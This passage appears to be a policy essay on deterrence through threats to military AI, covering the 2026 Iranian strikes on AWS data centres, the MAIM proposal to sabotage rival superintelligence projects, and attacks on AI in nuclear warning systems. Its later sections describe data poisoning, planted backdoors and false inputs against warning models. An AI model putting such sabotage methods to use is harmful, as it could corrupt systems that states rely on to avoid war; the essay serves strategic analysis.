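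The calculation assumes that the three attacks are independent. If they all rely on the same stolen password, the invader can block them all by changing it. After one demonstration, the invader would probably disconnect networks, replace credentials and reinstall its models, even without knowing which other attacks to look for. It must also believe that the other attacks exist, so the neighbour has to be convincing about them even when it is telling the truth. Each attack also costs money to prepare and maintain, so the strategy suits a rich state with a large cyber force better than a small neighbour.

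### Reliance and manual fallback

The invader's potential loss depends largely on how much it relies on AI. If its staff can no longer plan fuel deliveries themselves, an AI failure at sea could strand the whole fleet. Suppose this reliance raises L from 20 to 40. The threshold then falls to 0.2, so the neighbour can deter the invader with a much less convincing threat.

Suppose instead that the staff can take over within hours and the loss from the failure is only 5. The threshold rises to two thirds. The neighbour's attack works with probability 0.6, so the threat would not deter the invader even if the invader fully believed it and could not repair the flaw.

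Manual fallback therefore protects the invader against flaws it hasn't found, which patching can't do. It requires the military to keep training people for work that machines usually do faster, and a state that adopts AI to save staff may be reluctant to do that. But a threat gives the state a reason to train them, and the first effect of the neighbour's warning may be that the invader practises planning fuel deliveries on paper. Rehearsing with backup systems, as Kunertova advises NATO to do, and learning to spot faulty machines, as in the Chinese exercises, both make threats of this kind less effective.

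When civilian businesses such as banks, airlines and shops rely on the same few cloud providers, an attacker can punish a country by striking one company's buildings and disrupting all of those businesses.

### Open threats against data centres

A threat to bomb a data centre largely avoids the commitment problem, because the owner can't fix the vulnerability with a software patch, and knowing that a missile is within range doesn't make it much easier to stop. The target may still doubt that the attacker would carry out the threat, because such a strike is an act of war and invites retaliation. Gartzke and Lindsay note that the United States already uses its conventional strength in a related way, by declaring that it may answer cyberattacks with any instrument of national power.

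Iran showed in 2026 that a state would carry out such strikes. On 1 March, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to a company statement in *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* noted that Amazon initially didn't say whose drones they were.

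Iran's Revolutionary Guards soon claimed responsibility, saying they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that classified work stays in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data. If he is right, the strikes probably did little direct harm to American military AI.

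The strikes did a good deal of harm to civilian services. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware listed several major banks, two payments firms and a ride-hailing company among those affected. NDTV blamed the outages for a two-day closure of the Emirati stock market and for stranding tens of thousands of air passengers, though the war presumably caused much of that disruption.

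More than six months after the strikes, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some customers in both countries had permanently lost data. In July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

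Successful deterrence is hard to find in these events. The strikes came after the United States and Israel had attacked, so any earlier Iranian threat against the data centres had failed to prevent the war. The losses also fell mainly on Amazon, its customers and the Gulf states, whereas L in the deterrence condition is the loss to whoever decides whether to act. Washington might have been certain that Iran could hit a data centre in Bahrain and still have counted the loss as small. The Emirati government would count such a loss as much larger, and a future threat might affect its willingness to host American forces or companies.

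The strikes may have discouraged investors. The Emirates plan a data-centre complex that would draw five gigawatts of power, and officials had announced OpenAI as its first tenant. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease by September and the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI didn't comment, and the war may not be the reason. Even if it is, a company postponing an investment doesn't show that a state would abandon a military plan.

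Moving work elsewhere reduced the losses here too. Amazon urged its customers to switch to other regions, and the Emirates, which normally have strict rules against sending data abroad, let some organisations do so. Emirati officials have also suggested building data centres underground or placing drone defences beside them, which would make a future attack less likely to succeed. Both would be expensive, and AI data centres are harder to protect than the sites Iran hit. They tend to be far larger, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

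## Threatening to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI projects

In the island case, the neighbour threatens the invader's AI to prevent an invasion. A state might instead threaten a rival's AI to stop the rival from building it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence regime of this kind, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and would therefore be less likely to make one.

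### Why a state might sabotage a rival's project

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If only the United States had it, its military could use artificial scientists and engineers to field new weapons faster than other countries could respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but consider the pace of invention more important than any single weapon. They think a state in this position might even be able to attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation. An American promise not to attack would do little to reassure Russia, which would also be in danger if American developers lost control of their AI. With its survival at stake either way, Russia would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before the Americans finished it.

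The main danger described in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Analysts estimated that the United States led China by only a few months in 2025. In a recursion, a few months might be enough for the leader to pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a capable state could disrupt such a project fairly easily. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race.

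The proposed attacks form an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the saboteur whether milder measures are enough. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds other options, including hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. He considers the extreme options much less likely than cyberattacks.

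Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest ways to keep the regime stable. Governments should tell each other which projects they would regard as a threat and how they would respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and leave the centres unfortified. They should also accept inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. Besides MAIM, the paper's strategy calls for keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with other states.

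### A description and a recommendation

The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and that governments should work to maintain it. The authors were more cautious about the first claim in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they said they "expect it will become the default regime". A government could accept the first claim and still reject the second. If it expected sabotage, it might prefer to fortify its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

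There is little evidence that MAIM already operates. MIRI asked in April 2025 why, apart from export restrictions, nobody could yet see states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 are not evidence of MAIM, because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to estimate how likely the description is to come true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, and he divides the argument into three premises:

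- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both of those hold, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. The 25 per cent is not the probability that deterrence works, because Delaney's second premise also requires China to attack, and China would have nothing to attack if the threat alone had been enough.

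### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked first. Under MAD, a state retaliates when it detects an attack, whereas under MAIM it sabotages a dangerous project when it detects one, to prevent the event it fears.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
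| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A rival project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the state acts | After the event it fears | Before the event it fears |
| What the action destroys | The attacker's cities | A training run, chips or a data centre |
| What must survive for the threat to work | The victim's nuclear forces | The saboteur's ability to reach the project |
| What the target has left | Very little | Its researchers, its knowledge and any computers the attack missed |

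In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD effective. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough weapons survive to retaliate, and they are very likely to get through. Nuclear weapons rarely escape their owner's control, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and are unsure about the other three features.

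Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this applies the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM doesn't need attribution either, because a state will be less inclined to start a project that is likely to fail, whoever causes the failure. That is a fair point about deterrence by denial, but they also want early, mild sabotage to warn the racing state that worse will follow, and the state can't take it as a warning without knowing who sent it.

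A threat of sabotage is in one way more believable than a threat to retaliate under MAD, because sabotage could still save the state that carries it out. Once a country has lost its cities, destroying the attacker's won't bring them back, so an adversary might doubt that it would retaliate. But a saboteur also has much more to lose, because its own cities are intact and the rival might hit back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. MAIM requires both sides to stand ready for a first strike, which MAD made pointless.

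### How strong the threat would have to be

The deterrence condition from the island case, p × L > (1 − p) × G, also applies here. G is now the value of reaching superintelligence first, p is the racing state's estimate of the probability that sabotage will stop its project, and L is its loss if that happens.

The following numbers are invented. If a rival detects the project in time with probability 0.5, and sabotage then works with probability 0.6, it stops the project 30 per cent of the time. The racing state therefore holds back only if

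L > (0.7 / 0.3) × G ≈ 2.3 × G

If the prize is worth 100, the state must expect to lose more than 233 when its project fails.

Sabotaging the project is unlikely to cause such a large loss. The racing state would lose the money and time it had spent, but it wouldn't have had superintelligence if it had held back either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue similarly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the paper, that halting a programme voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If failure leaves the state only 10 worse off than holding back would, p must exceed 100/110, or about 0.91, which would require detection and sabotage to be about 95 per cent reliable each.

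Better sabotage can't make up for poor detection. If the rival still notices only half of all projects in time, even perfect sabotage gives p = 0.5, and L must exceed G. If detection improves to 0.9 and sabotage stays at 0.6, p rises to 0.54 and L need only exceed about 0.85 × G.

A state that stops may lose the race if its rival continues. Suppose it puts the expected loss from stopping at 20. In the original example, L would then have to exceed (70 + 20) / 0.3 = 300. The saboteur could remove this obstacle by limiting its own AI development. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own.

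A saboteur could increase L by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but that is deterrence by punishment, and MIRI thinks it would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. MIRI does note in MAIM's favour that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of wasting an enormous investment might deter them even when the expected value favours racing. But fear of a rival's superintelligence could make them more willing to gamble.

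### Whether a rival could see the project in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Satellites can see data centres, and intelligence agencies can track shipments of chips, but neither shows how good the resulting models are. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior American officials said R1 had surprised them.

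A state monitoring a rival's AI projects could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might overlook a new model design and respond too late. Deterrence also requires reassuring a rival that it won't be attacked if it holds back, and false alarms would undermine that reassurance.

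Arnold also thinks the two sides would have unequal access. At least a dozen American laboratories, many with poor security, work on leading models, while Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate. China might therefore detect an American project more reliably than the United States could detect a Chinese one. And a company that discovers a Chinese spy can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor its progress or to steal its model.

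Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself rather than MAIM. They expect states to develop better ways of checking on each other, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that verifies where chips are. The paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't carry out the threat until it sees that its rival has crossed a line, and it can't see that without inspections.

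In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests tying the threat to something visible, by threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. A state could watch for excavation without knowing what the rival's models can do. But it would still miss a small project that relied on better algorithms, as DeepSeek's did.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees the lack of visibility as a reason to move faster. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. A quick, transparent race would shorten that period. But racing states have good reason to hide their progress, so a race may not be both quick and transparent. In the same collection,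 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

### Automated AI research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research as a red line, an act that would provoke a response. They distinguish it from research in which AI assists people. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing all the research themselves. He expects the process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

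The AI companies' figures suggest that research is moving gradually towards this line. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks requiring a few days of a skilled researcher's time. People still set the research priorities, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

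None of these figures shows that a company has crossed the line, and how close a company seems to be depends on the measure. At Anthropic, AI wrote most of the code and led about a quarter of the research, but the company says it did none of that research without supervision. If the share of research led by AI kept rising, it isn't clear whether a rival should attack at 50 per cent, at 90 per cent or only once humans no longer supervised any of it. MIRI, Wildeford and Delaney call this problem "salami slicing", because each step is too small to justify a response.

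A company could also stay within the limit by having a person approve each experiment, even if the AI had designed it and the person rarely objected. A foreign government would need inspectors or spies inside the company to tell this from real supervision. Outsiders know the current figures only because the companies chose to publish them, and a company that feared sabotage could stop doing so. A rival could probably tell that American research was becoming more automated, but not when it had become fully autonomous.

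Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no adversary has shut down the American power grid. Delaney says Russian aircraft near NATO territory are more cautious than they would be if NATO never shot anything down, even though nobody knows exactly what would make NATO fire. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, and radar can track a jet, so neither example shows that a vague line works when one side can't see how close its rival has come to crossing it. Adversaries may also have left the grid alone for other reasons.

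It is also uncertain how much time a rival would have after the line was crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while one of their critics thinks it might be only days or weeks. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor both more easily, but such a line would delay many of AI's benefits and forbid activities that most governments now consider legitimate. Unless it was strict enough, it could also miss another cheap breakthrough like DeepSeek's.

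### Sabotage that only delays

During training, developers monitor a model's performance and save copies of it. MIRI points out that if a saboteur corrupts the model, they can go back to the last good copy, although they may not notice the damage immediately. Destroying hardware is also difficult. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware varies in design and ownership, and its owners could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises described in MIRI's analysis, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but did not stop them. The analyst acknowledges that the sample is small.

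A state racing to build advanced AI is hard to stop if it can start again. If a rival's sabotage has an independent 0.3 chance of stopping each of three attempts, the chance that it stops all three is only 0.027. In practice, the rival would learn from the first attempt where to look, so its chances of stopping later attempts would probably be higher.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to prevent superintelligence forever. They want it to give states some years to agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They argue that even unsuccessful deterrence would help, because the racing state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. If that state ignored repeated warnings, other governments would also know that its intentions were hostile.

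The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney describe China as about six months behind the United States. If Chinese sabotage delayed American developers by a year while China kept working, the United States would lose its lead and much of its reason to race. In the deterrence condition, that reduces G rather than raising p. But if American sabotage also delayed China by a year, the gap would stay the same.

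China might achieve the same result without destroying anything. It could steal an American model and stay close behind, although it might lack the computing power to make full use of the model. Delaney also suggests that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or falsely claim to have done so. Even a false claim could reduce the value of winning the race if it made American commanders reluctant to trust their own AI with military work.

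### Dispersed and hardened projects

Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to protect its projects by spreading training across several sites, hiding data centres or putting them underground. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that the threat therefore isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects are still concentrated and easy to find, and that dispersing or burying them would be slow and expensive. The two sides are partly discussing different attacks, since a saboteur might need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple a country's whole AI industry but only a few to interrupt one training run.

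Under MAIM, states should leave their AI projects vulnerable, because a protected project could frighten rivals into more drastic action. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see inside a project and attack it with a cyberattack instead of a missile. This is hard to reconcile with the MAIM paper's other aim of keeping advanced AI away from terrorists, because a company that leaves its network open to Chinese intelligence can't be sure that nobody else will get in.

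Other RAND analysts want to make AI projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both countries would also disperse and protect their data centres, monitor each other closely and avoid falling far behind.

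Which approach is safer depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither side gains a sudden and overwhelming advantage. If he is right, protecting data centres removes a temptation to attack and does little to weaken security. If recursive self-improvement could instead give one state a decisive lead within months, protection would take away its rivals' best means of stopping it, and they would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.

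### The risk of starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat as a vague deterrent that worked, but it also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that sabotaging an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue, and a missile strike on a data centre would be riskier still.

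Uncertainty about a rival's progress could also lead a state to attack too early. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack, so the rival would have reason to strike early. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the dangers critics describe come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreeing on warnings and a ladder of responses would make those states less likely to start with missiles. The argument is reasonable if governments already think this way, but if they don't, promoting MAIM might give them the idea. Mazarr sees no sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough,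 and says that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual.

Their views could change as AI improves. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a future AI crisis. Participants who thought that the first state to develop human-level AI would gain a major advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. These were exercises, but they suggest that beliefs about AI could matter as much as its real capabilities.

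James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI would make a nuclear power defenceless. An attacker would have to disable almost every weapon at once, using a plan it could never test in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. Leaders who accepted Fearon's argument would have much less reason to sabotage a rival's AI. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders may not accept it, and that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

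Even a limited attack could cause inadvertent escalation because, as Delaney observes, AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power. If China attacked an American data centre that trained a new model and also served the armed forces, American commanders might not know whether China wanted to stop the training run or weaken the armed forces before a war.

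## When the AI under attack serves nuclear forces

An invader whose fuel-routing software fails may lose its landing force. If the failure also disables its missile warning or cuts its link to its submarines, the invader may fear losing its nuclear deterrent. Suppose the invader and its neighbour both have nuclear weapons, and the invader uses an AI model to merge satellite and radar data into a picture of the ships and aircraft around the island. The same satellites and model help to detect missile launches. The neighbour warns that it will disable the model if the fleet sails.

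### How the threatened state might respond

A nuclear-armed invader that expects to lose its warning or communications can do more than sail or stay in port. It can disperse its missiles and submarines so that an attacker can't find them all, or authorise local commanders to fire if they lose contact with headquarters. It can also strike first, while its weapons still work. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, that attacks on the data behind military AI could increase this "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure on nuclear commanders.

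Let q be the invader's estimate of the probability that the neighbour will disarm it if it does nothing. Let D be its loss if that happens, and C the cost of a measure that would prevent it. The measure is worth taking when

q > C / D

In an example with invented numbers, D is 100. Striking first would still mean a nuclear war, so the harm might be 90, and q would have to exceed 0.9. The harm from delegating launch authority might be only 5, mostly from the added risk that a commander fires by mistake, so q need only exceed 0.05. A government would have to be almost certain of disaster before it struck first, but even a slight fear of disaster could persuade it to delegate. The neighbour might then see missiles leaving their bases, conclude that the invader was preparing for nuclear war and take similar precautions.

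### Attacks on shared sensors and networks

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term "entanglement" for the overlap between nuclear and conventional systems. In his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*, he argues that it could turn a conventional war nuclear without either side intending it. One state might attack a satellite or radar to gain a conventional advantage and, in doing so, degrade the other's nuclear warning or communications. The other state may mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, or fear that it will soon be unable to defend itself against one.

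In the island case, the neighbour disables the model only to hide its warships. The invader's commanders lose their picture of the sea, and their launch detection becomes unreliable. They would see the same thing if the neighbour were about to launch a nuclear attack. The same ambiguity can arise without AI, as in Hays's example of a jammed communications satellite.

AI creates less obvious connections. A ship-tracking model and a missile-warning model might use different satellites but share training data, a software supplier or a data centre. By attacking the ship-tracking model, the neighbour could then damage the warning model without knowing of the connection, and the invader might not know of it either. If the attack corrupted the warning model, the invader's missile warning could be impaired for weeks while the model was retrained, even if the neighbour had apologised. Wehsener and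 colleagues expect that future NC3 systems may be more closely integrated with conventional ones, which would make such accidents more likely.

Under its declared policy, Russia regards any attack on its NC3 as a potential justification for using nuclear weapons, according to Wehsener and colleagues. A state that attacked an AI system just to save a few ships could therefore give Russia grounds for nuclear use if that system also served its NC3.

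### Espionage that looks like preparation for attack

Before the crisis, the neighbour might plant spyware in the invader's military network to find out whether the fleet will sail. Good intelligence could prevent a war by showing that the invader was bluffing. But if the invader's security staff find the spyware close to the warning model, they have to decide whether it is there to gather intelligence or to tamper with the model. An intruder that can copy a model's files may also be able to alter them, so, as Whyte noted, the staff can rarely be sure.

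The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, in a book of the same name. A state breaks into a rival's networks partly to protect itself, but the rival can't be sure of its motives and feels threatened. The rival may respond by hacking back, which makes the first state feel less secure too.

Hoffman argues that machine learning could make the dilemma worse, because defenders as well as attackers would have reason to break in early. A defender that can't make its model safe against every deception may want to hack its rival to learn which one to expect. The rival has reason to fear the intrusion whatever its purpose, since the intruder keeps what it has learned even after the spyware is deleted.

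Hoffman writes about AI that defends computer networks, and he deliberately explores a possible worst case. His argument applies to nuclear warning only if states rely on machine-learning models for it and rivals can reach those models. Nuclear networks are usually harder to enter than ordinary ones, but an intrusion would be more alarming for that reason.

### False inputs to a warning model

An attacker could also make the invader's warning model report a missile attack that isn't happening. The neighbour has little reason to do this, since the invader might retaliate, but a third state that wanted the two to fight might try it. The neighbour might still try to discredit the model. Hoffman suggests that attackers could make a defensive system label harmless files as malware until its users stop trusting it. If the neighbour did something similar to a missile-warning system, one of the false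 alarms could come when the invader was ready to believe it.

The American practice of checking two independent sources gives some protection. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of fooling the infrared satellites and an independent 0.1 probability of fooling the radars, so that its probability of fooling both is 0.01. If one AI model merges the two streams and the attacker has a 0.1 probability of corrupting that model, the probability of a convincing false alarm rises to 0.1. Operators could restore this protection by checking the separate readings, but Wehsener and colleagues point out that analysts and policymakers often see only the output of such systems.

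An attacker might instead plant a backdoor that makes the model overlook certain missiles. Even the suspicion of a backdoor would do harm, because a screen showing no missiles would no longer reassure anyone. Wehsener and colleagues report that past failures left the Russian military worried about both missed attacks and false alarms, and that it also fears data poisoning.

These attacks are hypothetical. Fooling a warning system would probably be harder than fooling the vehicle detectors in the outdoor experiments, because a foreign government would know much less about the model.

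### How secrecy prevents either side from backing down

A state that sabotages NC3 will probably keep it secret so that the victim doesn't repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this secrecy is especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, where each side decides whether to stand firm partly by judging the other's ability to retaliate.

Suppose the invader's nuclear retaliation would normally work with probability 0.95, but with probability only 0.4 after the neighbour's sabotage. The neighbour gives way if it thinks the probability is at least 0.7, and the invader gives way if it thinks the probability is lower.

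| Situation | Neighbour's estimate | Invader's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neighbour gives way |
| Sabotage known to both and not repairable in time | 0.4 | 0.4 | Invader gives way |
| Secret sabotage | 0.4 | 0.95 | Neither gives way |

When both sides have the same estimate, one of them can see that it should back down. If the sabotage is secret, the invader remains confident in a deterrent that may fail while the neighbour no longer fears it, so each expects the other to yield.

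The neighbour may also overestimate how well its sabotage worked. If the invader has since retrained the model or built a backup command post, the true probability of retaliation might still be 0.8. Both sides would then enter the crisis overconfident. Attacks on AI make this mistake more likely because their effects are hard to predict.

If the invader discovers the sabotage during the crisis, its estimate drops suddenly from 0.95 to 0.4. The invader might back down, as it would have if both sides had known all along, or it might assume that a strike is imminent and delegate launch authority within minutes.

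### Exercises with officials and AI researchers

Wehsener and colleagues used interviews, workshops and a tabletop exercise to study how people would respond to AI in a nuclear crisis. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project, which brought together senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office with leading AI researchers, especially specialists in AI safety.

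In the exercise, BOUNDAR(ies), players acted as national security advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries. The organisers gave AI a larger role as the game went on. Players first dealt with the introduction of AI into nuclear systems and with adversaries who tried to match or outdo them. They then received merged data streams, and later an AI system that advised on decisions. An extra round introduced attacks on that system, and the last round added AI for choosing targets.

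The players trusted human sources more than machines. They often asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data, and worried most when they depended on a single system fed by merged data streams. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others doubted that this was technically possible. They also discussed the danger of leaders distrusting a system when it was right and trusting it when it was wrong.

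Despite these fears, players were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to measure its accuracy. Some would test it but not act on its output. Players had few objections to a program for reducing casualties, but a program that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, or to tell the adversary that their own AI was still experimental.

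Wehsener and colleagues go too far in saying the project "validated" several familiar risks, including the risk that poisoned data could cause paralysis or inadvertent escalation. The organisers wrote the attacks into the scenario, and the published findings describe what worried the players without showing how often an attack led them to escalate. The project also did not compare the crisis with a similar one without AI, and players considered geography, alliances and domestic politics as important as the technology.

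The mix of players also matters. The AI researchers asked whether the fictional systems were realistic, which the policy specialists couldn't judge. Wehsener and colleagues think officials without technical training would probably have produced very different results, and a real president's advisers in a missile crisis might well include no AI researchers.

### Whether the danger could make states cautious

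The players' distrust suggests some reason for hope, because a government that fears sabotage might limit its use of AI in nuclear command, and one that fears nuclear retaliation might avoid hacking anything connected to a rival's nuclear forces. James Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes support this view. Even if the neighbour corrupted the invader's warning model, it would still have to disable nearly all of the invader's missiles and submarines, and it could lose its cities if it made a mistake.

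General suspicion could also reduce the danger of secret sabotage. Suppose fear of hacking lowers the invader's confidence in its retaliation from 0.95 to 0.65. The invader then gives way whether or not the neighbour has sabotaged anything. If there has been no sabotage, the neighbour still puts the probability that the retaliation would work at 0.95 and gives way too.

But the neighbour can't be cautious about a nuclear connection it doesn't know exists. The invader's suspicion could also raise q, its estimate of the risk of being disarmed, above the low threshold for delegating launch authority. The effect of that suspicion depends largely on whether the invader has weapons that could survive an attack. A state with submarines at sea can wait. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A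 state that relies on a few missiles in known locations has much more reason to act quickly, so fear seems less likely to make it cautious.

### Separate systems and promises not to attack

The most direct remedy for entanglement is to give nuclear forces their own satellites, networks and AI models. The neighbour could then disrupt the invader's ship-tracking without affecting its missile warning. Separation is expensive, though, and a government may prefer some overlap if it discourages attacks on its conventional forces. Two models on separate networks could also share a flaw if the same developer trained them on the same data. A cheaper step would be to keep at least one sensor feed that reaches human operators without passing through a shared model.

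States could also promise not to attack each other's NC3. Wehsener and colleagues list measures ranging from public statements to multilateral agreements, including a norm against poisoning data on which safety depends. They see considerable obstacles to full arms control, partly because states do not yet know what they would gain or lose from the technology. They also report that participants worried that unclear red lines around AI in NC3 could be highly destabilising.

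A pledge would have to specify which systems it protected. States keep much of that information secret, and a military might refuse to spare a satellite that also guided conventional weapons. Compliance would be difficult to check, because an inspector who searched a network for spyware would learn a good deal about how to attack it. A ban on sabotage alone would still allow espionage. A ban on all intrusions might discourage hacking, but any spyware the victim found would look more like preparation for war.

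### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The two governments announced their agreement within a week, after Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts, which commit the two countries to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "AI".

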